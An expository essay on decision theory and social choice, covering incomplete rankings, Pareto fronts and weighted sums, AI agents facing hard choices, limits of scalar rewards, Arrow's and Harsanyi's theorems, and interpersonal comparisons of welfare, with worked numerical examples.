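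A person with absolute priorities needs a different remedy, because she violates Continuity. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) studies all the functions compatible with a given ranking and finds that only one is continuous if the ranking is lexicographic, apart from the choice of unit. For example, if pairs of numbers are ranked by the first number and then by the second, the only continuous linear function that never reverses the order is the first number, which doesn't record how the second breaks ties.

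### The Pareto front and its blind spot

Ranking by unanimity is the same as ranking by Pareto dominance, with each function as a criterion. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, so it contains exactly the maximal options. Multi-objective optimisation in engineering and computer science starts from Pareto dominance. For example, an engineer who wants a car to be safe and cheap can discard every dominated design.

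The front can change abruptly when the menu changes slightly. In an example from Gorno and Rivello, Ann has $1 to spend on two goods. Her first score for a bundle is the amount of the first good plus the amount of the second, and her second score is the amount of the first plus twice the amount of the second. The first good costs $1 a unit. If the second costs even slightly more than $1, spending everything on the first good is maximal, because anything else lowers her first score. But at exactly $1, a unit of the second good scores (1, 2) and dominates a unit of the first, which scores (1, 1). A tiny error in measuring the price could therefore make a dominated option look maximal.

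The usual way to choose a single option from the front is a weighted sum. We multiply each score by a weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. If all the weights are positive, the winner is always on the front. If the second score has a weight of zero, the winner might not be, since (5, 5) and (5, 4) get the same total.

But some options on the front can't get the highest total under any weights. Suppose A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another. If the first score has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, then A totals 10*w*, B totals 10(1 − *w*) and C totals 4. The totals of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which beats C whatever the weights are.

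| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |
| Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Highest worst score | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |

The reason is that a fair coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (5, 5), which dominate C. The toss therefore has a higher weighted total than C, whatever the weights. Its total is the average of A's and B's, so A or B must total at least as much as the toss, and hence more than C. If C scored (6, 6) instead, no such toss would dominate it, and equal weights would select it. Evren proves more generally that if the menu includes every mixture of its options, varying the weights finds all the maximal options and nothing else. His theorem requires a stricter kind of ranking, on which one lottery is better than another only if it scores strictly higher on every function.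 A drawback is that (5, 5) is no longer better than (5, 4).

Whether it matters that weighted sums miss C depends on whether the toss is better than C. If the scores are expected utilities and tossing a coin is allowed, the axioms imply that it is. But Independence here conflicts with Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, because the toss will end in A or B, and neither is better than C. Evren accepts that a toss can be better than C when neither of its prizes is. He also describes a stricter standard for choice, under which an option must be best according to at least one function or weighted average of functions. C fails that standard, although no option on the menu is better than C.

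If the scores are not expected utilities, the case for ignoring C is much weaker. Suppose the scores measure a city's medical care and its green space, and the city can build a hospital, a park, or a clinic with a garden (C). A coin toss between the hospital and the park would average (5, 5), but the residents would get only one of the two, so they might reasonably prefer the clinic.

One rule that selects C is to choose the option with the highest worst score. In suitable units, this rule can select any option on the front whose scores are all positive. If we divide each criterion by that option's score on it, the option scores 1 on everything. Another option could have a worst score above 1 only if it scored above 1 on every criterion, but then it would dominate the first option, and no option on the front is dominated.

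The rule's ranking depends only on the worst score, so it needs a tie-break to put (4, 9) above (4, 4). If we apply it to expected scores, it also violates Independence. A and B tie with worst scores of 0, so by Independence a coin toss between them should be exactly as good as either. But the rule ranks the toss higher, because its worst expected score is 5. A builder who adopts the rule can no longer use gambles to construct a cardinal scale.

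Another way to find C is to set a minimum for one score and maximise the other, though someone has to choose the minimum. Evren describes a textbook version, in which economists maximise one consumer's utility while holding everyone else's fixed. If we require at least 4 on the second criterion, only B and C qualify, and we choose C because it scores 4 on the first criterion while B scores 0.

### What setting the weights decides

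Suppose one hospital plan saves three lives and $2 million, and another saves one life and $5 million. If we measure money in millions and give both criteria equal weight, the totals are 5 and 6, so the second plan scores higher. If we measure money in tens of millions, the totals are 3.2 and 1.5, so the first plan scores higher. Equal weights valued a life at $1 million in the first calculation and $10 million in the second. Multiplying the weight on money by ten would keep the original ranking in the new units.

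A common fix is to rescale each criterion so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1. The two plans then score (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is a tie if the criteria have equal weights. If we add a third plan that saves $12 million but no lives, the first plan still scores (1, 0), but the second drops to about (0.33, 0.3). It now ranks below the first, although neither plan has changed. The exchange rate between lives and money therefore depends on which other plans are on the menu.

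Pareto dominance avoids this problem because it never compares one criterion with another. The worst-score rule doesn't add the criteria together either, but it does compare their numbers, so it depends on units too. It ranks (4, 4) above (3, 9), but doubling the first scale changes the options to (8, 4) and (6, 9) and reverses the ranking.

Choosing weights therefore means choosing an exchange rate for every trade-off that the front left open. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, which the philosopher Kangyu Wang presented in 2026, uses donated livers as an example. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the livers spend longer without a blood supply. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used US registry data to simulate hundreds of policies under seven distribution schemes. One policy ranked patients across the country by medical urgency minus a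 penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

Suppose a patient with an urgency of 35 is 1,000 km away and one with an urgency of 28 is at the donor hospital. With a penalty of one point per 100 km, the distant patient scores 25 and the local patient gets the liver. If we halve the penalty, the distant patient scores 30 and gets it instead. Once someone has set the penalty, the formula determines who gets each liver. Bertsimas and colleagues instead recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were, plotted the policies that no other policy dominated, and left the choice to policymakers.

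Designers of self-driving cars usually do set weights. The car's software scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then adds the weighted scores. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

### Identifying and resolving hard choices

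Wang argues that current AI agents have two problems with choices like these. The Identification Problem is that they can't tell when options are incomparable (he says "incommensurable"). The Resolution Problem is that, even if they could tell, they couldn't resolve such a choice the way people do, by deliberating until they prefer one option.

His argument for the Identification Problem covers both standard methods of optimisation. An agent that maximises a weighted sum treats any two options as better, worse or equal, so its method already assumes completeness. An agent that computes a Pareto front can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. A shopper might be indifferent between two bundles of fruit or find them incomparable, and in both cases neither bundle dominates the other. Even when one option is clearly better, as preventing the Holocaust is better than having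 a piece of cake, both can be on the front because each does better on some criterion.

This is right about raw criteria such as apples and oranges. But when the criteria are the functions in the shopper's own multi-utility representation, the bundles score the same on every function if she is indifferent between them, and each scores higher than the other on at least one function if she finds them incomparable. An agent with access to those functions can therefore tell indifference from incomparability.

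Some existing methods work with incomplete rankings. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) prices investments for someone with several utility functions and several estimates of the probabilities. With three utility functions and four estimates, for example, each option has twelve expected utilities, and the method optimises over all of them.

Cailloux and Destercke describe another method, ELECTRE III, in which options can be incomparable without a set of utility functions. In their simplified version, an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by two points or more on the remaining one. Neither (0, 0, 2) nor (1, 1, 0) is at least as good as the other, because the first does better on only one criterion and the second falls two points short on the third. But (1, 0,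 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equal, because each does at least as well as the other on two criteria and falls only one point short on the remaining one.

So programs can represent incomparability, but this simplified method is inconsistent. It treats (0, 0, 0) as equal to (1, 0, 0), and (1, 0, 0) as equal to (2, 0, 0), but (2, 0, 0) as better than (0, 0, 0).

Wang also thinks the Identification Problem may be solvable. He suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking. Wang has not tested the idea.

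The proposal requires someone to choose a range of permissible weights instead of a single set of weights. In the example of A, B and C, if the weight on the first score can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, A and B both total between 4.5 and 5.5, so C comes last in every model. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, A and B total between 3 and 7, and the order within each of the three pairs depends on the model.

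To find C, the agent also has to compare the options pair by pair. If it counts only each model's top-ranked option, C will never appear, however wide the range. The agent would then report a hard choice between A and B without noticing that C was incomparable with both.

When the models disagree, there may be a real gap in the person's ranking, or only a gap in what the analyst knows about it, a distinction drawn by Cailloux and Destercke. Suppose an analyst knows only that someone prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a criterion on which two options tie never affects how they compare. He can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but not how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2). Asking her more questions might reveal a definite preference, but if the gap is in her ranking itself, they will only confirm it. Wang separates his proposal from robust optimisation because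 robust methods assume that correct weights exist but are unknown. The calculations could be identical in both cases, so an agent can't learn from them which kind of gap it has found.

Large language models complicate Wang's argument because they can say that a choice is hard. He replies that a model asked whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker, not weighing goals of its own. This reply is less convincing for a model that goes on to book the flight, and Wang accepts that it is worth examining such systems as if they were making decisions. He has a better reply to the suggestion that we could detect hard choices by how evenly a model divides its probabilities between the options. A 50–50 split could mean that the options are incomparable, that they are equal, or that the model lacks information.

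Wang's main example of the Resolution Problem is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student deliberated and came to prefer joining, he would have changed what he cared about, which a coin toss would not have done. Ruth Chang similarly thinks that when the reasons for two options run out, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them, as Goodman explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

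Software can already modify its own goals to a limited extent, but Wang argues that people still design how it does so, for their own purposes. He is not sure we should want software to go further. An agent that could revise its objectives to settle a hard choice might also revise them in ways that harm people, and perhaps only people should make some trade-offs. Resolution also creates a separate problem for anyone building a measure of value, because if two people start with the same set of functions and resolve the same choice differently, we can't predict from the set what either will come to value.

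### Whether one reward can express every goal

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an AI system a number called a reward after each step, and the system learns to maximize the total. The reward hypothesis is the claim that such a reward can express any goal. Goodman rejects it, arguing that hard choices show that a single number can't always represent what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject it, but distinguish several reasons why a reward might fail.

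One reason to use several scores applies even when all outcomes are comparable. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't express some goals that extend over time. Suppose a robot must press a red or blue button in one room and then in another, and its goal is to press the same colour both times. For red–red to score higher than red–blue, the reward in the second room must be higher for red than for blue. For blue–blue to score higher than blue–red, it must be higher for blue. No rewards satisfy both conditions. But a single score works if the robot's record of its situation includes the first button it pressed, because the second reward can then depend on whether the colours match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention reward machines, which add this kind of memory.

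Memory wouldn't help with absolute priorities, which need a lexicographic list of rewards, as in Shakerinava and colleagues' route-planning example. Incomplete preferences need a set of functions or some other representation that can leave pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest scores in the form of intervals or lists, and also mention CP-nets, diagrams that record preferences about one feature while holding others fixed, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal is meat.

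By 2026, the objections to a universal scalar reward had become more specific than Goodman's. Wang, citing work by Michael Bowling and colleagues, says that a single reward function presupposes completeness. In December 2025, Aryal constructed the full set of compatible functions from the ranking itself, without using lotteries. When there are finitely many outcomes, a finite list of inequalities defines this set, so standard linear programming can search it. A designer could use this to check whether a comparison holds for every compatible function before choosing one function.

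A defender of scalar rewards can reply with Aumann's result. A system doesn't need to represent all of a person's values to act acceptably on them. If its reward is higher for one outcome than another whenever she thinks the first is better, it will never choose an outcome she thinks is worse than another available one. The reward will settle her hard choices in one way, but she may not mind if any of the maximal options is acceptable to her.

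This defence works only if the system has the right function, and it usually has to learn that function from what people choose. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, may have picked arbitrarily between incomparable cities, or may have formed the preference while deliberating. A system that assumes every choice reveals a preference will treat arbitrary picks as evidence of an exchange rate that the person doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend learning rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values.

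## Putting different people on one scale

Even if every person had a well-behaved utility function, these billions of functions would rank outcomes differently. A universal measure would still need a rule that combines them into one overall ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this if it has to meet four conditions, each of which sounds modest. The rule takes a complete, transitive ranking of outcomes from each person and returns one complete, transitive ranking for society. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the conditions, which are roughly these:

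1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
3. Irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y, not on what anyone thinks of a third outcome.
4. No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

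The theorem applies whenever there are at least three outcomes and a finite number of people, two or more. Majority voting, for example, fails the first condition, because of a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three outcomes like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
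| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Whatever society picks, a majority would prefer something else. The earlier comparison of three jobs on pay, interest and location produced the same kind of cycle, with criteria in place of voters.

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, thinks majorities can be consistent when most people agree, as in their outrage at a famine, but go in cycles when people divide a cake and each wants the biggest share. With three people, an equal division loses to giving the first two half each, which loses to a split of 70%, 0% and 30%, which loses to the equal division. Because questions about welfare often involve dividing things, a builder can't rely on majorities to answer them.

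Sen blames the impossibility on the information that Arrow's framework leaves out. Arrow shared a view common among economists of his time, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish a policy that takes away someone's only meal from one that takes away her second dessert, if she ranks each policy below its alternative.

Sen proved in 1970 that giving each person a cardinal scale is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. To say how strongly someone prefers x to y, we have to compare the gap between x and y with another gap. That brings in a third outcome, which the condition on irrelevant alternatives forbids. Avoiding the impossibility while keeping that condition requires comparing different people's utilities.

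### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Suppose policy A leaves two people at welfare levels of 2 and 9, and policy B leaves them at 4 and 5. An evaluator could compare gains and losses, and say that the second person gains more from A (4 units) than the first person loses (2 units). Or she could compare levels, and say that the first person is worse off under A than anyone is under B.

Roberts describes which rules each kind of comparison allows, if the rule must still meet Arrow's other conditions:

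| What the builder can compare | Rules available to her |
|---|---|
| Each person's own outcomes, in order or by size of gain | None |
| Gains and losses of different people | Weighted sums of utility |
| Levels of different people | Rules that follow one person's level in each outcome, such as the level of the worst off |
| Both gains and levels | Both of these kinds and some others |

If she can compare only gains and wants to treat everyone alike, she has to use the unweighted sum, as utilitarians do, and she will choose A. If she can compare only levels, treats everyone alike and gives worse-off people at least as much weight as others, she has to judge each outcome by its worst-off person, and she will choose B. This is the maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Utilitarians and Rawls therefore disagree partly about what we can compare.

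Even with both kinds of comparison, Roberts finds the choice of rules surprisingly narrow. Suppose an evaluator thinks levels of 8 and 14 are exactly as good as levels of 10 and 10, because the higher total makes up for the inequality. If only comparisons between the numbers have meaning, she can halve them all and add 5 without changing what they mean. This turns 8 and 14 into 9 and 12 but leaves 10 and 10 the same. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 also leaves 10 and 10 the same, but turns 8 and 14 into 6 and 18. She must therefore judge all these pairs equally good, so she can't become more averse to inequality as it grows.

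Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects to the assumption behind such limits. Theorists require the ranking to stay the same when we double everyone's numbers, because we may only have halved the unit, as when we switch from kilograms to half-kilograms. But the doubled numbers could also mean that everyone is actually twice as well off, and the ranking might reasonably change in that case. Similarly, 6 and 18 might describe a more unequal society rather than the old one in new units. Nebel counts it in a theory's favour if its ranking stays the same under such changes, but he denies that every acceptable theory must have this property. If he is right, the builder has more rules to choose from, though she still has to compare people to use them.

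### A weighted sum without the weights

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about lotteries, without first assuming any comparison between people. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* presents the theorem for a fixed population, with three assumptions. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the ranking of what is better overall does too. The third, unanimity, is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together, these assumptions imply that overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

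We can see why with two people, Maya and Leo. Suppose three outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Maya's utility | Leo's utility | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither benefits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maya benefits | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Leo benefits | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Another outcome might give each of them a utility of 0.5 for certain. Maya and Leo are both indifferent between this outcome and a coin toss over which of them benefits, because the toss also gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. By unanimity, the outcome and the toss are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking obeys the axioms, the toss is worth the average of 3 and 2. The outcome is therefore also worth 2.5, which is 3 times Maya's utility plus 2 times Leo's. The same reasoning works for any other combination of utilities.

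The weights of 3 and 2 came from the last column of the table, whose values we had to supply. If we had valued Leo's benefit at 200, the overall ranking would still have met Harsanyi's assumptions. We could also multiply all of Leo's utilities by ten, since his unit is arbitrary, and divide his weight by ten to compensate. So the theorem determines the form of the builder's measure, but not how much Leo's benefit matters compared with Maya's.

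In another theorem, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. This gives her no reason to favour anyone, but it doesn't determine the weights. To set them, she still has to compare Maya and Leo by judging whether it would be better to be Maya with her benefit or Leo with his, and two observers might judge differently.

Some people also reject Harsanyi's assumptions. Anyone who would rather toss a coin for the kidney than choose who gets it will deny that the overall ranking satisfies Independence, even if each patient's own ranking does.

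### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi believed that he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Sen and the economist John Weymark replied that he had only shown how to add up numbers that describe people's attitudes to gambling. Suppose Maya and Leo would each value a second extra decade of life as much as the first. On a scale from 0 for no extra years to 1 for twenty, they each score ten years at 0.7 instead of 0.5, only because they dislike gambling. Their scores add up to 1.4, but the values they place on those years add up to 1.

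| | Sum of lottery utilities | Sum of welfare, if each decade does equal good |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years for each | 1.4 | 1 |
| Twenty years for one, none for the other | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian who cares about welfare would be indifferent between these outcomes, but the sum of lottery utilities is higher for equal shares. Weymark adds that using a sum is a matter of convention. If we replace each person's utilities with their squares, as with the traveller's, overall value is no longer a weighted sum of the new numbers.

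Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi by asking whether this utilitarian could accept his assumptions. She ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, so she considers three outcomes equally good: ten years for each person, twenty for Maya alone, and twenty for Leo alone. If she also accepts Harsanyi's assumptions about gambles, she must rank outcomes by *m* times Maya's lottery utility plus *l* times Leo's, for some weights *m* and *l*. The three outcomes are then equally good only if 0.7*m* + 0.7*l*, *m* and *l* are all equal. This requires both weights to be zero, but unanimity requires them to be positive.

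So she can't accept Harsanyi's assumptions unless the two scales agree. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove this for any number of people, given continuous utilities and enough diversity in people's preferences. Anyone else who accepts the assumptions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers, though the weights may be unequal.

A utilitarian can still avoid this conclusion by rejecting unanimity for gambles. Maya prefers ten years for certain to a coin toss between twenty years and none. If both give her the same expected welfare, a utilitarian might see no reason to defer to her caution. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that Harsanyi's position is coherent, but not that everyone must accept it.

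Greaves goes further and denies that there was a real disagreement. In her view, utilitarians before the 1940s used words like "well-being" without settling which cardinal scale they meant, so Harsanyi could choose the lottery scale because there was no other precise quantity to confuse it with. Her account of how people used the words is persuasive. But someone who thinks that each decade does Maya equal good has made a definite claim about Maya's welfare, and Greaves needs to explain why that claim doesn't already fix a scale.

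John Broome and Mathias Risse tried to answer the objection with measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that they found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation. Neither position gives the builder weights for different people's utilities.

### How the unit decides the result

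The obvious way to get weights is to rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule and add them up. But there are several such rules, and they can select different options. Suppose two people have these utilities for four options:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If person 1's utilities have a weight of 1 and person 2's have a weight of *r*, option a totals 1 and option b totals 0.1 + *r*. So b has the higher total if *r* is above 0.9, and a has the higher total if *r* is below 0.9.

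One rule gives everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. These utilities already have equal ranges, so *r* is 1 and b wins. Another rule gives everyone the same variance, which measures how far a person's utilities spread around their average. The variances here are about 0.177 and 0.25, so we divide each person's utilities by the square root of their variance, which is 0.42 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. That makes *r* about 0.84, and a wins.

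| Rule | *r* | Total for a | Total for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | b |
| Equal variances | 0.84 | 2.38 | 2.24 | a |
| Equal variances, with d removed | 0.95 | 2.22 | 2.34 | b |

The last row shows that the equal-variance rule's result can also depend on an option nobody would choose. Option d is worse than b for both people, but removing it changes the variances, and the rule then selects b instead of a.

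The equal-range rule depends on the menu too, as it did with the hospital plans. If we remove c and d, which b dominates, person 1's utilities run only from 0.1 to 1, and a and b tie after we rescale them. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called this rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that nobody needs to consider can affect the result.

Both rules also leave out how much people care. As with the two travellers, one person might find the differences between the options enormous while the other barely notices them, even if their preferences over lotteries are those in the table.

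People have long disputed whether there is a fact about who cares more. In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's reply that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them to our own.

Some philosophers have appealed to evolution to argue that wants may work in much the same way in all humans. Livers do, because natural selection favoured livers that work well and because we share ancestors. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, objects that people learn much of how they think from their culture, and cultures differ. He concludes that comparisons may still be possible in some cases, once we include how genes, culture and technology evolve together. Those comparisons would not be precise enough to give the builder a value of *r* to two decimal places.

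### Money, healthy years and satisfaction

In practice, economists often avoid the question by measuring everyone's benefits in a common unit. Each unit has an answer to it built in.

Willingness to pay measures a benefit by the most a person would pay for it. Suppose a city can build a noise barrier beside only one of two streets, which have the same number of residents. Residents of the rich street would pay $500 each and residents of the poor street $100 each, even though they lose the same amount of sleep. If the city goes by total willingness to pay, it will build the barrier on the rich street. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, makes the general point that this method favours the rich, because an extra dollar tends to matter less to them. The method would measure welfare correctly only if a dollar did everyone the same amount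 of good.

A quality-adjusted life year is one year of life multiplied by a score for health, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. If a treatment raises ten people's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years, it produces 10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 quality-adjusted life years, as many as a treatment that gives one person ten more years in full health. Treating these results as equal assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone and that one set of health scores suits everyone. A pianist and a singer might disagree about whether losing the use of a hand is worse than losing one's voice. Pivato asks what justifies using the same index for people with very different goals, and notes that this is close to the problem the index was meant to avoid.

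A life-satisfaction year is one point on a scale of life satisfaction, usually from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Raising one person from 4 to 6 for five years counts the same as raising ten people from 7 to 8 for one year. This assumes that people use the scale the same way and that every step is worth the same. Sen doubts that satisfaction measures deprivation well, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and want only what they can get. Such a person might report a 7, so a survey would show little room for improvement in her life. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that people's satisfaction depends on whom they compare themselves with, and on aspirations that perhaps shouldn't affect public decisions.

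Rawls proposed comparing people's resources instead, and Sen their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Incomes and lifespans are easier to compare than feelings. But reaching a single number still requires choosing weights, now between the parts of a good life rather than between people. Someone has to decide, for example, how much freedom is worth a year of health.

### Rough comparisons

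We may not need exact weights to settle some questions. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. Few people doubt that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even though nobody can measure the loss or the gain in units of welfare.

Under what Sen calls partial comparability, the builder accepts a range of weights instead of a single set, and ranks one option above another only if it has a higher total on every set in the range. Suppose Nero gains one unit from the fire and a million other Romans each lose one. Pareto dominance can't rank the outcomes, because Nero prefers the fire. But if the builder allows Nero's unit to count for between a thousandth and a thousand times as much as another Roman's, the fire is worse on every weighting in that range.

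In the example with options a, b, c and d, the result depends on the range allowed for *r*. If *r* can be anything from 0.95 to 1.2, b has the highest total throughout. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, a and b are unranked, because b beats a only when *r* is above 0.9. Option b still beats c and d, even if neither the equal-range rule nor the equal-variance rule is correct.

This is the same method as a multi-utility representation, with each set of weights giving one function. It shares the drawback that the builder has to decide which functions to include. A range of weights wide enough to satisfy everyone could leave her with little more than Pareto dominance. But Pivato points out that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly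 disease.

He also argues that we already make such comparisons in our own lives. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or start a degree has to compare the lives of people she might become, who may have different personalities and want different things. If she can do that reasonably well, it would be odd if she could make no comparisons between herself and her neighbour. But her possible future selves, unlike her neighbour, share her memories, so this is better evidence for rough comparisons than for precise ones.

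According to Pivato, the resulting ranking may have gaps because we don't know enough about how well off people are, or because there is no fact about which of two people is better off when their levels of well-being are close. Research could narrow the range of weights indefinitely only if there is such a fact.

### A measure of social inefficiency

In August 2026 Gonczarowski and Segev published a more ambitious result. They construct a cardinal measure of how far any option falls short of the best available one for society, using only people's preferences over lotteries. They prove that it is the only measure, apart from the choice of one unit for all cases, that satisfies six axioms:

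1. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, x is no more inefficient than y, and if someone also finds x better, it is less inefficient.
2. It makes no difference which person has which preferences.
3. The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Removing options does not change the differences in inefficiency among those that remain, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for her as before.
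5. Adding exact copies of the whole society, each making the same choice separately, does not change the differences either.
6. Something on the menu has an inefficiency of zero.

The first and third axioms lead to a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. The fourth fixes each person's unit, the second makes the weights equal, the fifth turns the total into an average per person, and the sixth sets the zero.

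To calculate the measure, we rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the Pareto frontier, which here includes undominated lotteries. We then average the rescaled utilities for each option and subtract that average from the highest average available. For options a, b, c and d, the frontier consists of a, b and the lotteries between them. Person 1's utilities on the frontier run from 0.1 to 1, so c and d, which she gives 0, fall slightly below 0 on her new scale.

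| Option | Person 1, rescaled | Person 2, rescaled | Average | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | −0.11 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| d | −0.11 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.56 |

Before rounding, d is exactly ten times as inefficient as c. This means that having c for certain is as good for society as a 10% chance of d and a 90% chance of a. Gonczarowski and Segev also show how to interpret such ratios when the options come from different menus or involve different numbers of people.

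Unlike the equal-range rule, the measure never changes when we add or remove a dominated option, so it avoids Arrow's complaint. But undominated options can still affect it. Suppose we add an option e, worth −1 to person 1 and 1.01 to person 2. Person 1's range on the frontier grows from 0.9 to 2, so the gap between a and b matters less on her scale. The two options tied before, but now b averages about 0.77 while a still averages 0.50. The measure therefore violates Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives, which is how it avoids his impossibility theorem.

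For a universal measure, we could try to stop these reversals by fixing one menu of every possible outcome. Each person's unit would then depend on the most extreme undominated outcomes imaginable for her, and someone whose utilities had no upper limit would have no unit.

The axioms also include ethical assumptions. The third rules out any concern for how chances are distributed, as in the kidney case. Gonczarowski and Segev accept this because they want to measure efficiency, not fairness. The second, together with the rescaling, gives the same weight to someone who barely cares about the result as to someone whose life depends on it, if their preferences over lotteries look alike. This seems reasonable for their purpose, which is to compare ways of allocating school places or rooms when nobody can pay. They study a common method in which people take turns, in random order, picking from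 what is left. They prove that no other method that uses only people's rankings, and gives them no reason to lie, can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%. Using their measure to judge what is better overall would mean assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake.

### When people's own rankings have gaps

All of these rules require each person to have a complete ranking. If people can't rank some of their own options, even unanimity becomes hard to apply. The ordinary Pareto condition does not apply when a policy is better for everyone except one person, who finds her two possible lives incomparable. It seems natural to extend the condition slightly, so that an outcome is better if all but one person prefer it and the remaining person does not prefer the alternative.

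Sakamoto (2024) proves in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* that this extension leads to cycles. In his example, three talented people can each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist, and their success can be A+, A or A−. Each prefers more success within the same career but finds different careers incomparable, whatever the level of success in each.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
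|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, A | Artisan, A+ | Artist, A− |
| 2 | Scholar, A− | Artisan, A | Scholar, A+ |
| 3 | Artist, A+ | Artisan, A− | Scholar, A |
| 4 | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Scholar, A− |
| 5 | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Artist, A+ |
| 6 | Scholar, A+ | Artist, A− | Artist, A |

The first two people have the same careers in outcomes 1 and 2 but more success in outcome 1, so outcome 1 is better for them. The third person is an artist in one outcome and a scholar in the other, and can't compare the two. Outcome 1 is therefore better overall under the extended principle. In the same way, each outcome in the table is better than the one below it, and outcome 6 is better than outcome 1, which completes a cycle. Tarsney and colleagues found a similar cycle with two people, where only one of them had to be better off at each step. Sakamoto's result shows that requiring near-unanimity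 doesn't prevent such cycles, because the construction works for any number of people. It also works when some people exist in only one of the outcomes.

A related principle for ties also fails. Suppose we call two outcomes equally good when one person can't compare them and everyone else is indifferent. We could then turn a scholar at level A into an artist, and the artist into a scholar at level A+, without making the outcome better or worse. After doing this for each person in turn, we would have to call the new society only as good as the original, even though everyone is better off. This applies the small-improvement argument to a whole society, and is a reason to treat such outcomes as incomparable instead of equal.

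Sen prefers to respond to gaps by letting society's ranking be incomplete as well. Sakamoto objects that this gives each person a kind of veto. If 999 people would be better off under one of two options, but one person's lives under the two are incomparable, the options may go unranked.

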